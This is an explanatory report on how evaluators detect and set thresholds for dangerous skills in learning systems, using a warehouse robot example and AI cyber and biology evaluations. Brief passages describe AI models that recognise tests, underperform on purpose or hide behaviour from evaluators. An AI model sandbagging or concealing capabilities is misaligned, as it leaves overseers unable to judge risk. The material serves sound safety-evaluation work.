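The designers run an untrained robot in the same aisle to set the floor. To set the ceiling, they copy the trained robot and reward the copy for clearing barriers. This need not take long, since Stooke and colleagues greatly improved their agent on some new tasks with about 30 minutes of extra training. However, the copy is deliberately trained in the unsafe skill, so the designers should keep it in the simulator and delete it afterwards. If the untrained robot succeeds in 10 of 100 trials, the robot under test in 85 and the copy in 95, the relative score is (85 − 10) / (95 − 10), or about 0.88. If the copy did no better than the untrained robot, the designers would suspect that the probe was broken.

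The designers also have to stop the robot from learning during the test. They switch off training, clear the robot's memory before each trial and keep the results away from the task generator, which might otherwise start making similar layouts. If they keep the robot's memory between attempts, they should record how many attempts they allow, because AdA usually did better when it could attempt a task several times and remember what had happened.

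Finally, the designers divide their probes into development probes and final probes, much as Anthropic does. They can use the development probes as often as they like while improving the task generator. A colleague who doesn't work on the training keeps the final probes and runs them only on a checkpoint the company intends to use. If a final probe shows that the robot can move barriers and the designers change the training in response, that probe is no longer independent, and the colleague has to build a new one.

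## What do success and failure on a probe show?

A robot that stops in front of a barrier may be unable to move it or may have had no reason to try. Psychologists faced the same uncertainty with animals, and an experiment from 1930 is still a good guide to resolving it.

### Rats that already knew the maze

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a difficult maze, once a day for 17 days. Ormrod (2008) describes the groups, and two textbook charts, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* and Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, give the results:

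| Group | Food at the end of the maze | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always fed | Every day | Errors fell steadily |
| Never fed | Never | Errors fell only a little |
| Fed late | From day 11 | Errors fell sharply on day 12, to the level of the always-fed rats |

The late-fed rats first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so day 12 was their first run with a reason to expect it. One meal could hardly have taught them the route, because the always-fed rats had needed many meals to do as well. Time in the maze doesn't explain the sudden improvement either, because the never-fed rats had spent just as long there. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the late-fed rats had learned the layout during the days without food but had not used what they knew.

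Testing those rats on day 10 would have given a false negative, a result that wrongly suggests a learner lacks a skill. A false positive wrongly suggests that the learner has the skill. For an unsafe skill, a false negative is usually more dangerous, because the designers may then use the learner without safeguards.

### What can hide a skill in a machine

Elicitation is anything testers do to bring out a learner's best performance, such as giving clearer instructions, tools, extra attempts or brief further training. In Tolman and Honzik's experiment, the elicitation was food.

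An unclear goal can hide a skill from the tester. If the designers tell the warehouse robot to reach a loading bay, it may stop at the barrier and wait because it is used to people clearing the aisles. The designers would learn more by telling it to clear the aisle itself. A learner may also be unable to take the test at all. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of a dog that has some intelligence but scores zero on a written intelligence test designed for people because it can't read the questions.

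Missing tools can also make a learner do worse on a probe. Claude Mythos Preview looked for security flaws partly by running programs to check its guesses, so it would probably have found fewer if Anthropic had only let it read the code.

Language models may also refuse a task, in which case a tester can train a copy of the model to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A model may also recognise that it is being tested or underperform on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that behavioural tests therefore cannot prove that a model lacks an ability unless the tester assumes that the model is cooperating.

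Sometimes a learner fails a probe because the task is impossible. DeepMind's XLand agents never scored on a few percent of their test tasks, and the researchers found that even a human could not have succeeded at these. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one a rare physics bug put the target out of reach.

### Thirteen attempts instead of one

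A learner that fails once may succeed if it can try again. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* measured this for AdA, the later DeepMind agent. The researchers gave AdA 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 attempts at each of 1,000 unfamiliar tasks and scored only the last attempt. The task restarted with each attempt, but AdA kept its memory. Its parameters did not change, so any improvement came from what it remembered.

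With more attempts, AdA's score rose on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain came from the second attempt, but scores kept rising up to the thirteenth, even though AdA never had more than six attempts at a task in training. On one hand-written task, in which combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end, AdA spent its first attempts trying different combinations. With eight attempts, it did nearly as well as a copy trained on the test tasks.

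The researchers also gave 30 hand-written tasks to human players, whose scores rose with practice too. The players reported that the game lagged, which may have lowered their scores. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* suggests that complicated controls were the likely obstacle in at least one task that AdA could solve and the players could not. Failing such a task doesn't show that people can't understand the puzzle, and testers should be equally careful when interpreting a machine's failure.

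AdA's first attempt shows what the agent can do when it first meets a task, while its thirteenth shows what it can work out from experience. The warehouse designers should choose the number of attempts to match the robot's real job. If the robot keeps its memory through a working day and meets the same blocked aisle 13 times, a probe with one attempt could seriously understate the danger.

### How much elicitation changes language models' scores

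McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of extra effort on language models. They work mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the government. Six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, took five tests with far more tokens than usual, so that they could reason and use tools for longer. The models could also submit new answers, up to 999 times. The table gives the average gains in percentage points (for HealthBench, the first gain is in the test's own points):

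| Test | Usual token limit | Higher limit | Gain from more tokens | Gain from more answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
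| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The effect of extra tokens also varied widely between models, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. Still, a tester who allowed only one answer would have underestimated the models on every test. Keeping to the usual token limit would have underestimated them by a lot on two tests, but not by much on the others.

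Feedback also increased the benefit of extra answers, which added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it was not. Some of that difference may come from guessing, although the experiment excluded multiple-choice questions, which are the easiest to guess.

McFadyen and colleagues gave full credit if any of a model's answers was correct. That makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can see which attempt works, but less so for medical advice, where a patient may not know which answer to believe. When they counted only the first or last answer in the tests without feedback, scores fell on most tests, and most of all on HealthBench.

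The paper also reanalysed an earlier set of 71 hacking exercises. All ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show their full ability. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, which suggests that a fixed small budget will understate the abilities of today's models more than it did those of older models.

Readers often can't tell how hard a tester tried. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, reviewed thousands of papers that evaluate language models. Of the full papers they checked that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. They also illustrate how small omissions could compound. If nine settings each let a model show only 90% of its ability and their effects multiply, the model shows 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of its ability. This isn't an estimate, because real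 settings interact and can make up for one another. A reported failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill if the paper doesn't report the settings.

### Brief training as a probe

If instructions and extra attempts don't bring out a skill, a tester can fine-tune a copy of the learner, which means training it further, for a short time on the probe itself. The tester gives an untrained copy the same practice. If the already-trained copy improves much faster than the untrained one, its earlier training must have given it something useful.

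Baker and colleagues proposed evaluating their hide-and-seek agents this way. They reset the last layer of each trained agent's network to fresh values, then trained the agents on five new tests. They compared these agents with untrained networks and with agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations (called explorers here).

| Test | What the agent has to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
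|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find and lock a box among six rooms, then return to the start | Better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Better than both |
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes go behind a wall and report how many went to each side | Slightly worse than the explorers |
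| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | As well as the untrained networks in the end, but slightly slower to learn |

The advantages in the first three tests were small. In the shelter test, the hiders oddly had no head start, even though they had built forts out of boxes for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were so entangled with the rest of what they had learned that training could not easily reuse them. Replacing the last layer may have made this worse, because that layer turns a network's internal activity into actions. A tester who relied on this probe would have wrongly concluded that the hiders had no skill at building, although that skill was visible in their games.

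Baker and colleagues also tested copies saved at each stage of the game. Memory, as measured by the two locking tests, improved during training. Performance on the building tests did not follow the agents' progress in hide-and-seek, and the changes in object counting seemed temporary. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports temporary gains in image models too, and warns that a weak score in the final model doesn't mean the model never had the ability. The warehouse designers should therefore run their probes on several checkpoints, particularly if they might go back to an earlier one.

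DeepMind's researchers got a much clearer result in XLand. They trained their finished agent for another 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes, on each of several hand-written tasks, and gave an untrained network the same practice. They compared scores with a theoretical maximum, one point at every step, which no player could quite reach:

| Agent | Average share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Untrained network after 30 minutes' practice | 9% |
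| Finished agent before practice | 39% |
| Finished agent after 30 minutes' practice | 77% |

On most of the tasks, the untrained network never scored. In one task, the agent had to lead another player, who was trying to stay close to it, onto a particular floor. The finished agent failed at this before the extra practice but succeeded consistently afterwards.

### Does the training reveal the skill or teach it?

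The leading task also illustrates the main objection to fine-tuning as a probe. The agent may have learned to lead other players during the 30 minutes of fine-tuning. Its earlier training had taught it to move around and keep others in view, which would have helped it learn to lead even if it had never done anything similar. The untrained network had neither skill, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the agent already knew how to lead or was just better prepared to learn.

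The objection is sound in general, since fine-tuning can certainly teach. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* found that it took six different image models beyond what they could do before. The remedy is a better control. Instead of comparing the learner only with an untrained copy, the tester should also compare it with a copy that had the same training except for the part under suspicion. For the warehouse robot, this would be a copy that had practised driving for just as long, but in aisles without boxes. The comparison is then:

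learning advantage = (learner's score after practice − its starting score) − (control's score after practice − its starting score)

Suppose the designers give each of these robots 50 practice runs at clearing a barrier:

| Robot | Success before | Success after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot under test | 5% | 80% | 75 points |
| Copy that practised only driving | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Untrained copy | 0% | 2% | 2 points |

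The robot under test has an advantage of 73 points over the untrained copy and 60 points over the copy that can drive. Therefore, 60 of the 73 points came from practising with boxes, and the other 13 came from knowing how to drive.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared eight pairs of language models. In an earlier phase, one model in each pair could control its rewards through its actions, while its twin had matched experience without that control. Both then practised a new task. In every pair, the model that had had control improved more from its own starting score than its twin did, by an average of 4.02 points.

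On two versions of the task, these models started slightly behind their twins. After four training updates they were 9.66 and 12.21 points ahead, and after 16 updates both groups had reached the same level, near the maximum. A tester who looked only at the final scores would have seen no difference, so scores during practice matter as much as the final one. Since the faster models started behind, their lead suggests that they were better at learning the task, not that they could already do it. So even with a matched control, quick learning shows only that earlier training helped.

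To find out whether the skill was already there, the tester can use training that gives the learner a reason to use the skill without teaching it how. Food, for example, gave the rats a reason to reach the end of the maze but no information about the route. A developer could similarly train a language model to stop refusing requests, using examples with no technical content, and then test its hacking skills. If the model can now write a working attack, the training can't have taught it how. The warehouse designers could reward their robot for touching barriers but not for moving them. If it then pushed them squarely out of the way, it must have already known how to do so.

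Another option is to limit how much the training can teach. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains only some of a model's parameters and uses learning speed to look for behaviour the model may be hiding. The fraction trained was critical to finding hidden behaviour reliably, presumably because training more parameters can teach a behaviour quickly even if the model didn't already have it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for separating teaching from elicitation.

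Very large differences in learning speed are easier to interpret. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, the filtered models resisted further training for far longer than models with earlier safeguards.

Fine-tuning can also produce a false negative by damaging the learner. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training a language model on another model's writing can reduce its abilities, and that mixing in examples of its own writing recovers most of the loss. A tester should therefore check the model on ordinary tasks after fine-tuning. If it has become worse at those too, its failure on the probe is only weak evidence that it hadn't learned what the probe tests.

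If the robot will keep learning at work, it may not matter much for safety whether the 50 practice runs revealed its skill or taught it, because it could soon get that much practice there. The difference does matter if its training is over, because a robot that needs practice can't move the barrier on its first day.

### Success without the skill

Chance is the simplest cause of a false positive. In one XLand test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp. It began throwing objects around, and a slab happened to land against the edge of the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place and walked up it. It used the slab cleverly, but this one success doesn't show that it could build a ramp when it needed one. It failed other tasks that required several ramps.

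Repeating the test helps rule out luck, though the number of repeats needed depends on sampling error. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. A model with a 5% chance of a lucky success in each of five runs will succeed at least once 23% of the time, but at least twice only 2% of the time.

Repeating a probe does not rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut can work every time. In XLand's "Stop Rolling" task, the agent had to keep a sphere off the floor without holding it. An earlier version of the agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting reward during each brief fall. The later version threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, as the designers had intended. Both versions earned reward, but only the later one had learned to stop a rolling sphere. The designers could have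 excluded the shortcut by giving reward only when the sphere stayed off the floor for several seconds.

A learner may also have memorised the solution. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items to ChatGPT models in about a year. The usual control is a new, equally hard version of the test with different details, such as a barrier at a slightly different angle.

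Success on a probe may also come partly from the testing equipment. In the Object Counting test, Baker and colleagues froze the agent's network and trained a small classifier to read the number of boxes from its internal activity. Even a random network can preserve some information about its inputs, and a trained classifier may be able to extract it, so they trained a second classifier on a frozen random network as a baseline. Only a score above that baseline is evidence that the agent had learned to keep track of hidden objects.

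### Reading the results together

The pattern of results across the probe and its controls often shows whether the robot has the skill, which a single score rarely does. The conclusion still applies only to conditions like those of the test. Burden recommends describing an ability by the demands it can meet, such as the largest maze a system reliably solves, instead of reporting a percentage. The warehouse designers could likewise report the heaviest barrier their robot can move.

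The table below assumes that the designers have run enough trials and that the robot is not underperforming on purpose.

| Result with the barrier | Result of the comparison | What the designers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Also succeeds in new layouts, where an untrained robot fails | The robot has the skill under these conditions |
| Succeeds | Fails when small details change | It has memorised a solution or found a shortcut |
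| Succeeds | An untrained robot does about as well | The probe is too easy to show a skill |
| Fails | Also fails to reach the bay in an empty aisle | The probe shows nothing about barriers |
| Fails | Pushes a box of the same size and weight aside | It may be able to move the barrier but treat it differently, so it needs clearer directions or a stronger motive |
| Fails at first | Succeeds with clearer directions or more attempts | It has the skill when it gets that help |
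| Fails at first | Learns much faster than a copy that practised only driving | Box practice brought it close to the skill, and it may already have had it |
| Fails at first | Learns no faster than a copy that practised only driving | There is no sign that box practice helped, but the training may have failed to draw on a skill it has |
| Fails despite strong elicitation and brief training | Still does well on ordinary tasks, and another robot can pass the probe | It probably lacks the skill, at least under the conditions tested |

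## At what level of performance should a skill count as learned?

A robot that moves a barrier in 85 trials out of 100 has clearly learned to move barriers. If it succeeds in only 3, whether it has learned the skill depends on the level of performance its designers require. They could base this threshold on the harm the robot might do, the consequences of a wrong decision, the performance of people or other robots, or the difficulty of the tasks the robot can manage.

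### Working back from the harm

A low success rate can still be dangerous if the learner gets many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a learner succeeds on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. The designers can also start from the total risk they will accept. To keep that risk below 5% over 100 attempts, they need a success rate below about 0.05% per attempt, or one in 2,000.

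The 63% in the formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the robot can always move 1% of barriers and can never move the rest. If it makes 100 attempts at one barrier chosen at random, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1%. If it instead tries 100 different barriers chosen at random, the chance is about 63%.

The number of attempts depends on what happens after a failure. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, point out that attackers may get only one chance to use an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. An exploit that works 1% of the time is much less useful to an attacker with one chance than to someone who can keep trying unnoticed. In one test they describe, Claude Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose publicly known exploits were unreliable.

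### What a wrong decision costs

The designers might restrict a harmless robot or release a dangerous one. Suppose they put the probability that the robot has the skill at P, and a missed skill would cost 19 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, doing nothing has an expected cost of 19P, and restricting the robot has an expected cost of 1 − P. Restricting it is cheaper when:

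19P > 1 − P, which means P > 1/20

For any pair of costs, the rule is:

act if P > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed skill)

At a ratio of 99 to 1, the designers should act once P exceeds 1 in 100. The rule holds only if acting prevents all of the harm. If the restrictions prevented only half of it, the designers in the first example should wait until P was nearly 1 in 10.

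This rule sets how sure the designers need to be, but they still have to work out which test score makes them that sure. Suppose the company once gave many robots 20 quick trials each and then tested them all thoroughly. Of the robots that never succeeded in the quick trials, 2% had the skill, compared with 8% of those that succeeded once. With a cutoff of 5%, one success in 20 is enough to act.

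Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a decision that fits this reasoning. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, but applied strong safeguards anyway. Companies rarely publish how likely or how serious they judged each possible mistake to be, so outsiders can't check whether such decisions are consistent.

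### Comparing the learner with someone else

Anthropic based several of its reference levels for biology on human performance. On virology questions that included images, the reference level was the average expert score of 0.221, and Mythos Preview scored 0.574. For a test of predicting and designing RNA sequences, Anthropic took two levels from the scores of 57 specialists: the 75th percentile and the best individual score. The model's average exceeded the 75th percentile but did not exceed the best score.

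To find out whether a model will help people do harm, testers need to compare people who have the model with people who don't. In another of Anthropic's trials, biologists without weapons experience wrote a laboratory plan for producing a virus. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if those using the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of a possible 18. They averaged 4.3, fewer than the group with only the internet but far above Anthropic's threshold.

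The right comparison depends on when the skill becomes dangerous. A skilled forklift driver would be a poor standard for the warehouse robot, because the robot could endanger someone behind a barrier long before it drives that well. The designers could instead use the copy they deliberately trained to clear barriers, and count a robot as having the skill once its score is halfway between the untrained robot's and that copy's. But if they train the copy badly, its score will be low and other robots will seem more skilled than they are.

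The Angoff method is a standard way for examiners to set a pass mark when no natural comparison exists. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. Each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly, and the panel adds up the average estimates. For three questions with average estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the pass mark is 1.8 out of 3. Testers could adapt this by imagining the least capable learner that would still be dangerous. The result would depend on how well the experts could picture such a learner, which is hard when nobody has seen one.

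### The hardest task the learner can do

A success rate means little without knowing how hard the tasks were. Item response theory, a branch of the science of testing, places learners and tasks on the same scale. In the version that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe, the probability of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the learner's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the learner succeeds half the time. A tester can therefore report the difficulty at which success falls to 50%, such as the barrier weight that the robot moves in half its trials.

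METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a similar idea for its time horizons. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the same model look less capable. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of eight hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. Its odds are 1 to 1 at eight hours, 2 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at two hours, so its 80% time horizon is two hours. If success fell more steeply with length, the two horizons would be closer together.

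An 80% horizon suits a customer who needs reliable work. For a dangerous skill, the tester may need a success rate far below 50%, because someone with 100 attempts can make use of a 1% success rate. On the same curve, the model would succeed 1% of the time at tasks of nearly 800 hours. The curve is not reliable that far beyond the test tasks, but it shows how badly a 50% horizon could understate what a persistent attacker might achieve.

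Anthropic also converts scores into hours of human work. In one of its tests of AI research skill, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic counts a 200-fold speedup as eight hours of work and a 300-fold speedup as 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard software around it and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version. The same model was therefore below the eight-hour level or above the 40-hour level depending on the software, so a threshold has to specify the test conditions.

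### Ruling a skill out and ruling it in

Someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, so the pool is a good test for ruling people out. But someone who passes it may still be nowhere near ready. Swimming another cold strait of the same width would be strong evidence that someone could swim the Channel, though someone who failed might still manage the Channel on a better day.

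Testers of AI systems use both easy and hard tests to check for dangerous skills. If a learner fails an easy test, that can rule out a dangerous skill, provided the skill requires what the test measures and the learner was trying. Passing a hard test can show that the learner has the skill if the test closely resembles the dangerous task. A learner that passes the easy tests but fails the hard ones could be above or below the threshold for having the skill.

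Cybench has become too easy a test. Its 40 puzzles come from hacking competitions, and in each one the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 puzzles, and it solved every puzzle every time. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models. A perfect score doesn't show whether a model is just good enough for these puzzles or far better.

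Item response theory gives a mathematical reason for this. The information that one attempt provides about a learner's ability is:

information = a² × P(1 − P)

Task generators measure a task's learnability as P(1 − P), where P is the learner's probability of success. This value approaches zero as success becomes nearly certain, so an attempt then provides almost no information. Anthropic ran into this problem when it used item response theory to combine hundreds of tests into one index of general capability. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its position on the index more uncertain.

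Cheng and colleagues report results from ExploitBench, one of the harder hacking tests that soon followed. It breaks the development of an exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers and uses 41 real flaws in a browser component. The top tier means running any code the attacker likes in that component. Mythos Preview reached it for 21 of the flaws. No other model reached it with the same software, although one did for two flaws with its own software. Because the tiers get harder, testers can see how far a model got, not only whether it passed.

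The definition of success also affects the result. In ExploitGym, another hacking test, Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 tasks when it had to use the flaw the testers had chosen, and in 226 when any flaw counted. The stricter count better measures whether the model can exploit a given flaw, but the higher count is more relevant to a threshold based on harm, since an attacker can use any flaw that works.

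Anthropic had no such replacement for its tests of AI research skill. The tests were meant to rule the skill out, but Mythos Preview exceeded top human performance on all of them. Anthropic then relied mainly on its experience of using the model. It asked 18 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. The executive responsible for the safety policy judged that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the basis for this judgement is hard to show to outsiders.

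### Hacking thresholds at three companies

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has compared their thresholds for hacking. The table gives its wording in shortened form, including an earlier version of Anthropic's:

| | Anthropic (earlier wording) | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind ("Cyber uplift level 1") |
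|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Help with attacks, or automation of them | Automation that lets attackers do more | Help with attacks |
| Trigger | The model can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | The model removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
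| Safety margin in the wording | None | A higher level, "Critical", follows | None |
| Left to judgement | What is "significant" or "sophisticated" | What is "reasonably hardened" | How much help is enough, and what is "severe" |

None of these thresholds includes a test score, a success rate or a number of attempts. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" leave the decision to each developer and make companies hard to compare. It explains that companies use capability thresholds as a compromise between measuring the computing power used in training, which is easy but a poor guide to danger, and estimating the risk itself, which is what matters but is hard to do.

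Mythos Preview would probably have reached OpenAI's "High" level, though this depends on how the definition is read. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulation had no active defences, so the target may not count as reasonably hardened. But in Anthropic's tests, the model had taken complete control of ten fully patched programs, which fits the part of the definition about finding and exploiting flaws.

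Anthropic has since dropped hacking from the thresholds in its main safety policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in December, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic went beyond what its policy required when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking skills.

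### A threshold with a number

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of models by 9, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 81.

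The number has been hard to apply. In April 2026, Anthropic compared the recent rise in its capability index with the earlier trend. Progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the data. The company nevertheless decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers in daily work. It attributed the faster progress to human research.

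By August, Anthropic's public report put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's own estimate of the speedup was about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argued from the same policy and METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

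On 9 November, Anthropic published its view that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this announcement on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. The two positions are compatible because the policy covers both expected and observed progress.

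The number helped by giving everyone the same quantity to argue about. But when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, there is almost no reason to treat a company that measures 1.97 differently from one that measures 2.03. A threshold this uncertain needs a margin, such as a first set of safeguards at 1.5.

Anthropic has had difficulty setting margins. An early version of its policy called for a buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its methods could not confidently predict such a buffer. In 2025 it allowed lighter safeguards for models "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds but did not quantify the distance. In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for automated research.

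### Fixed numbers or judgement?

The main argument for a fixed number is that a company can't adjust it after seeing an inconvenient result. The people who judge whether a model is dangerous often work for the company that would lose money if they said yes. Outsiders can also check a number more easily than an overall impression. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 case did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

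A fixed number can give a false sense of precision. Anthropic set 0.80 as the mark for a notable result on one long virology task. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81, a difference too small to justify treating them differently. Fixed numbers also become outdated as tests get too easy, and they cover only the dangers someone thought of in advance. Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

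The decision to withhold Mythos Preview is probably the best argument for using judgement, since no threshold in the policy required it. But judgement made the company more cautious in that case, and the objection to judgement is mostly that a company can use it to explain away an unwelcome result. It therefore seems sensible to let a fixed number trigger safeguards automatically, and to let people add safeguards below that number but not waive them above it. This would cause more false alarms, particularly as tests become too easy, but the company could deal with those by choosing a better test before it trains the next model.

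### A level for the warehouse robot

The warehouse designers base the threshold on the risk of harm. They expect a barrier to block the robot's route while someone is behind it about five times a year, and they want the yearly chance that the robot moves it to stay below 5%. They assume the robot will try every time, since they can't rely on it to keep taking the detour, so they can allow a success rate of about 1% per encounter.

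An untrained robot moved the barrier by accident in 10 trials out of 100. At that rate, it has a 41% chance of moving at least one barrier in five encounters, so these barriers don't protect people even from a robot that has learned nothing. The designers replace them with barriers so heavy that an untrained robot doesn't move any in 1,000 trials.

They then set the threshold at a 1% success rate with the new barriers, on whichever probe the robot does best. If it succeeds even once in a first round of 20 trials, they keep it away from people until they have run more trials to estimate its true success rate. A few days without the robot would be far less than a twentieth as bad as an injury, so even a small probability that it has the skill justifies the delay.

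To leave a safety margin, they repeat the probes with barriers three-quarters as heavy. If the robot moves these lighter barriers more than 1% of the time, they pause its training and check which tasks the generator has been producing, even though the robot can't yet move the barriers in the warehouse. They write down these rules before testing. Anyone on the team can ask for a stricter level, but nobody can relax it for a robot that has already taken the test.

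## How many trials are needed to declare a skill present or absent?

The warehouse designers have set their threshold at a 1% success rate with the new, heavier barriers. They can only estimate a robot's success rate from its successes and failures, so they have to decide how many trials are enough. A robot that moves 1% of barriers has an 82% chance of failing all of its first 20 trials.

### When every trial fails

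If the robot succeeds with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, testers rule out any success rate that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which means p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is called the 95% upper bound. It is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

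| Failures without a success | Upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A robot that fails its first 20 trials could therefore have a success rate of nearly 14%, and the designers need 299 consecutive failures to show that the rate is below 1%. If the threshold were one success in 2,000 attempts, they would need about 6,000. Running that many trials is easy in a fast simulator but expensive with language models. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 299 runs would cost roughly $1,500 to $4,500, and 6,000 runs up to $90,000.

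The 95% means that a robot at or above the threshold would pass this test at most 5% of the time. But a robot that passes isn't necessarily 95% likely to be safe, because that also depends on how likely it was to have the skill before the test.

Clean test results are strong evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones, as calculations in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) show. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model does something harmful 1% of the time or only 0.5%. After 458 harmless answers, the odds of the higher rate fall to a tenth of what they were. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 harmless answers only reduce the odds to 77% of what they were.

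All of this assumes that the robot would use the skill if it had it. Tolman and Honzik's unrewarded rats could have gone through the maze 299 times without showing what they had learned.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Most real tests use far fewer trials. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

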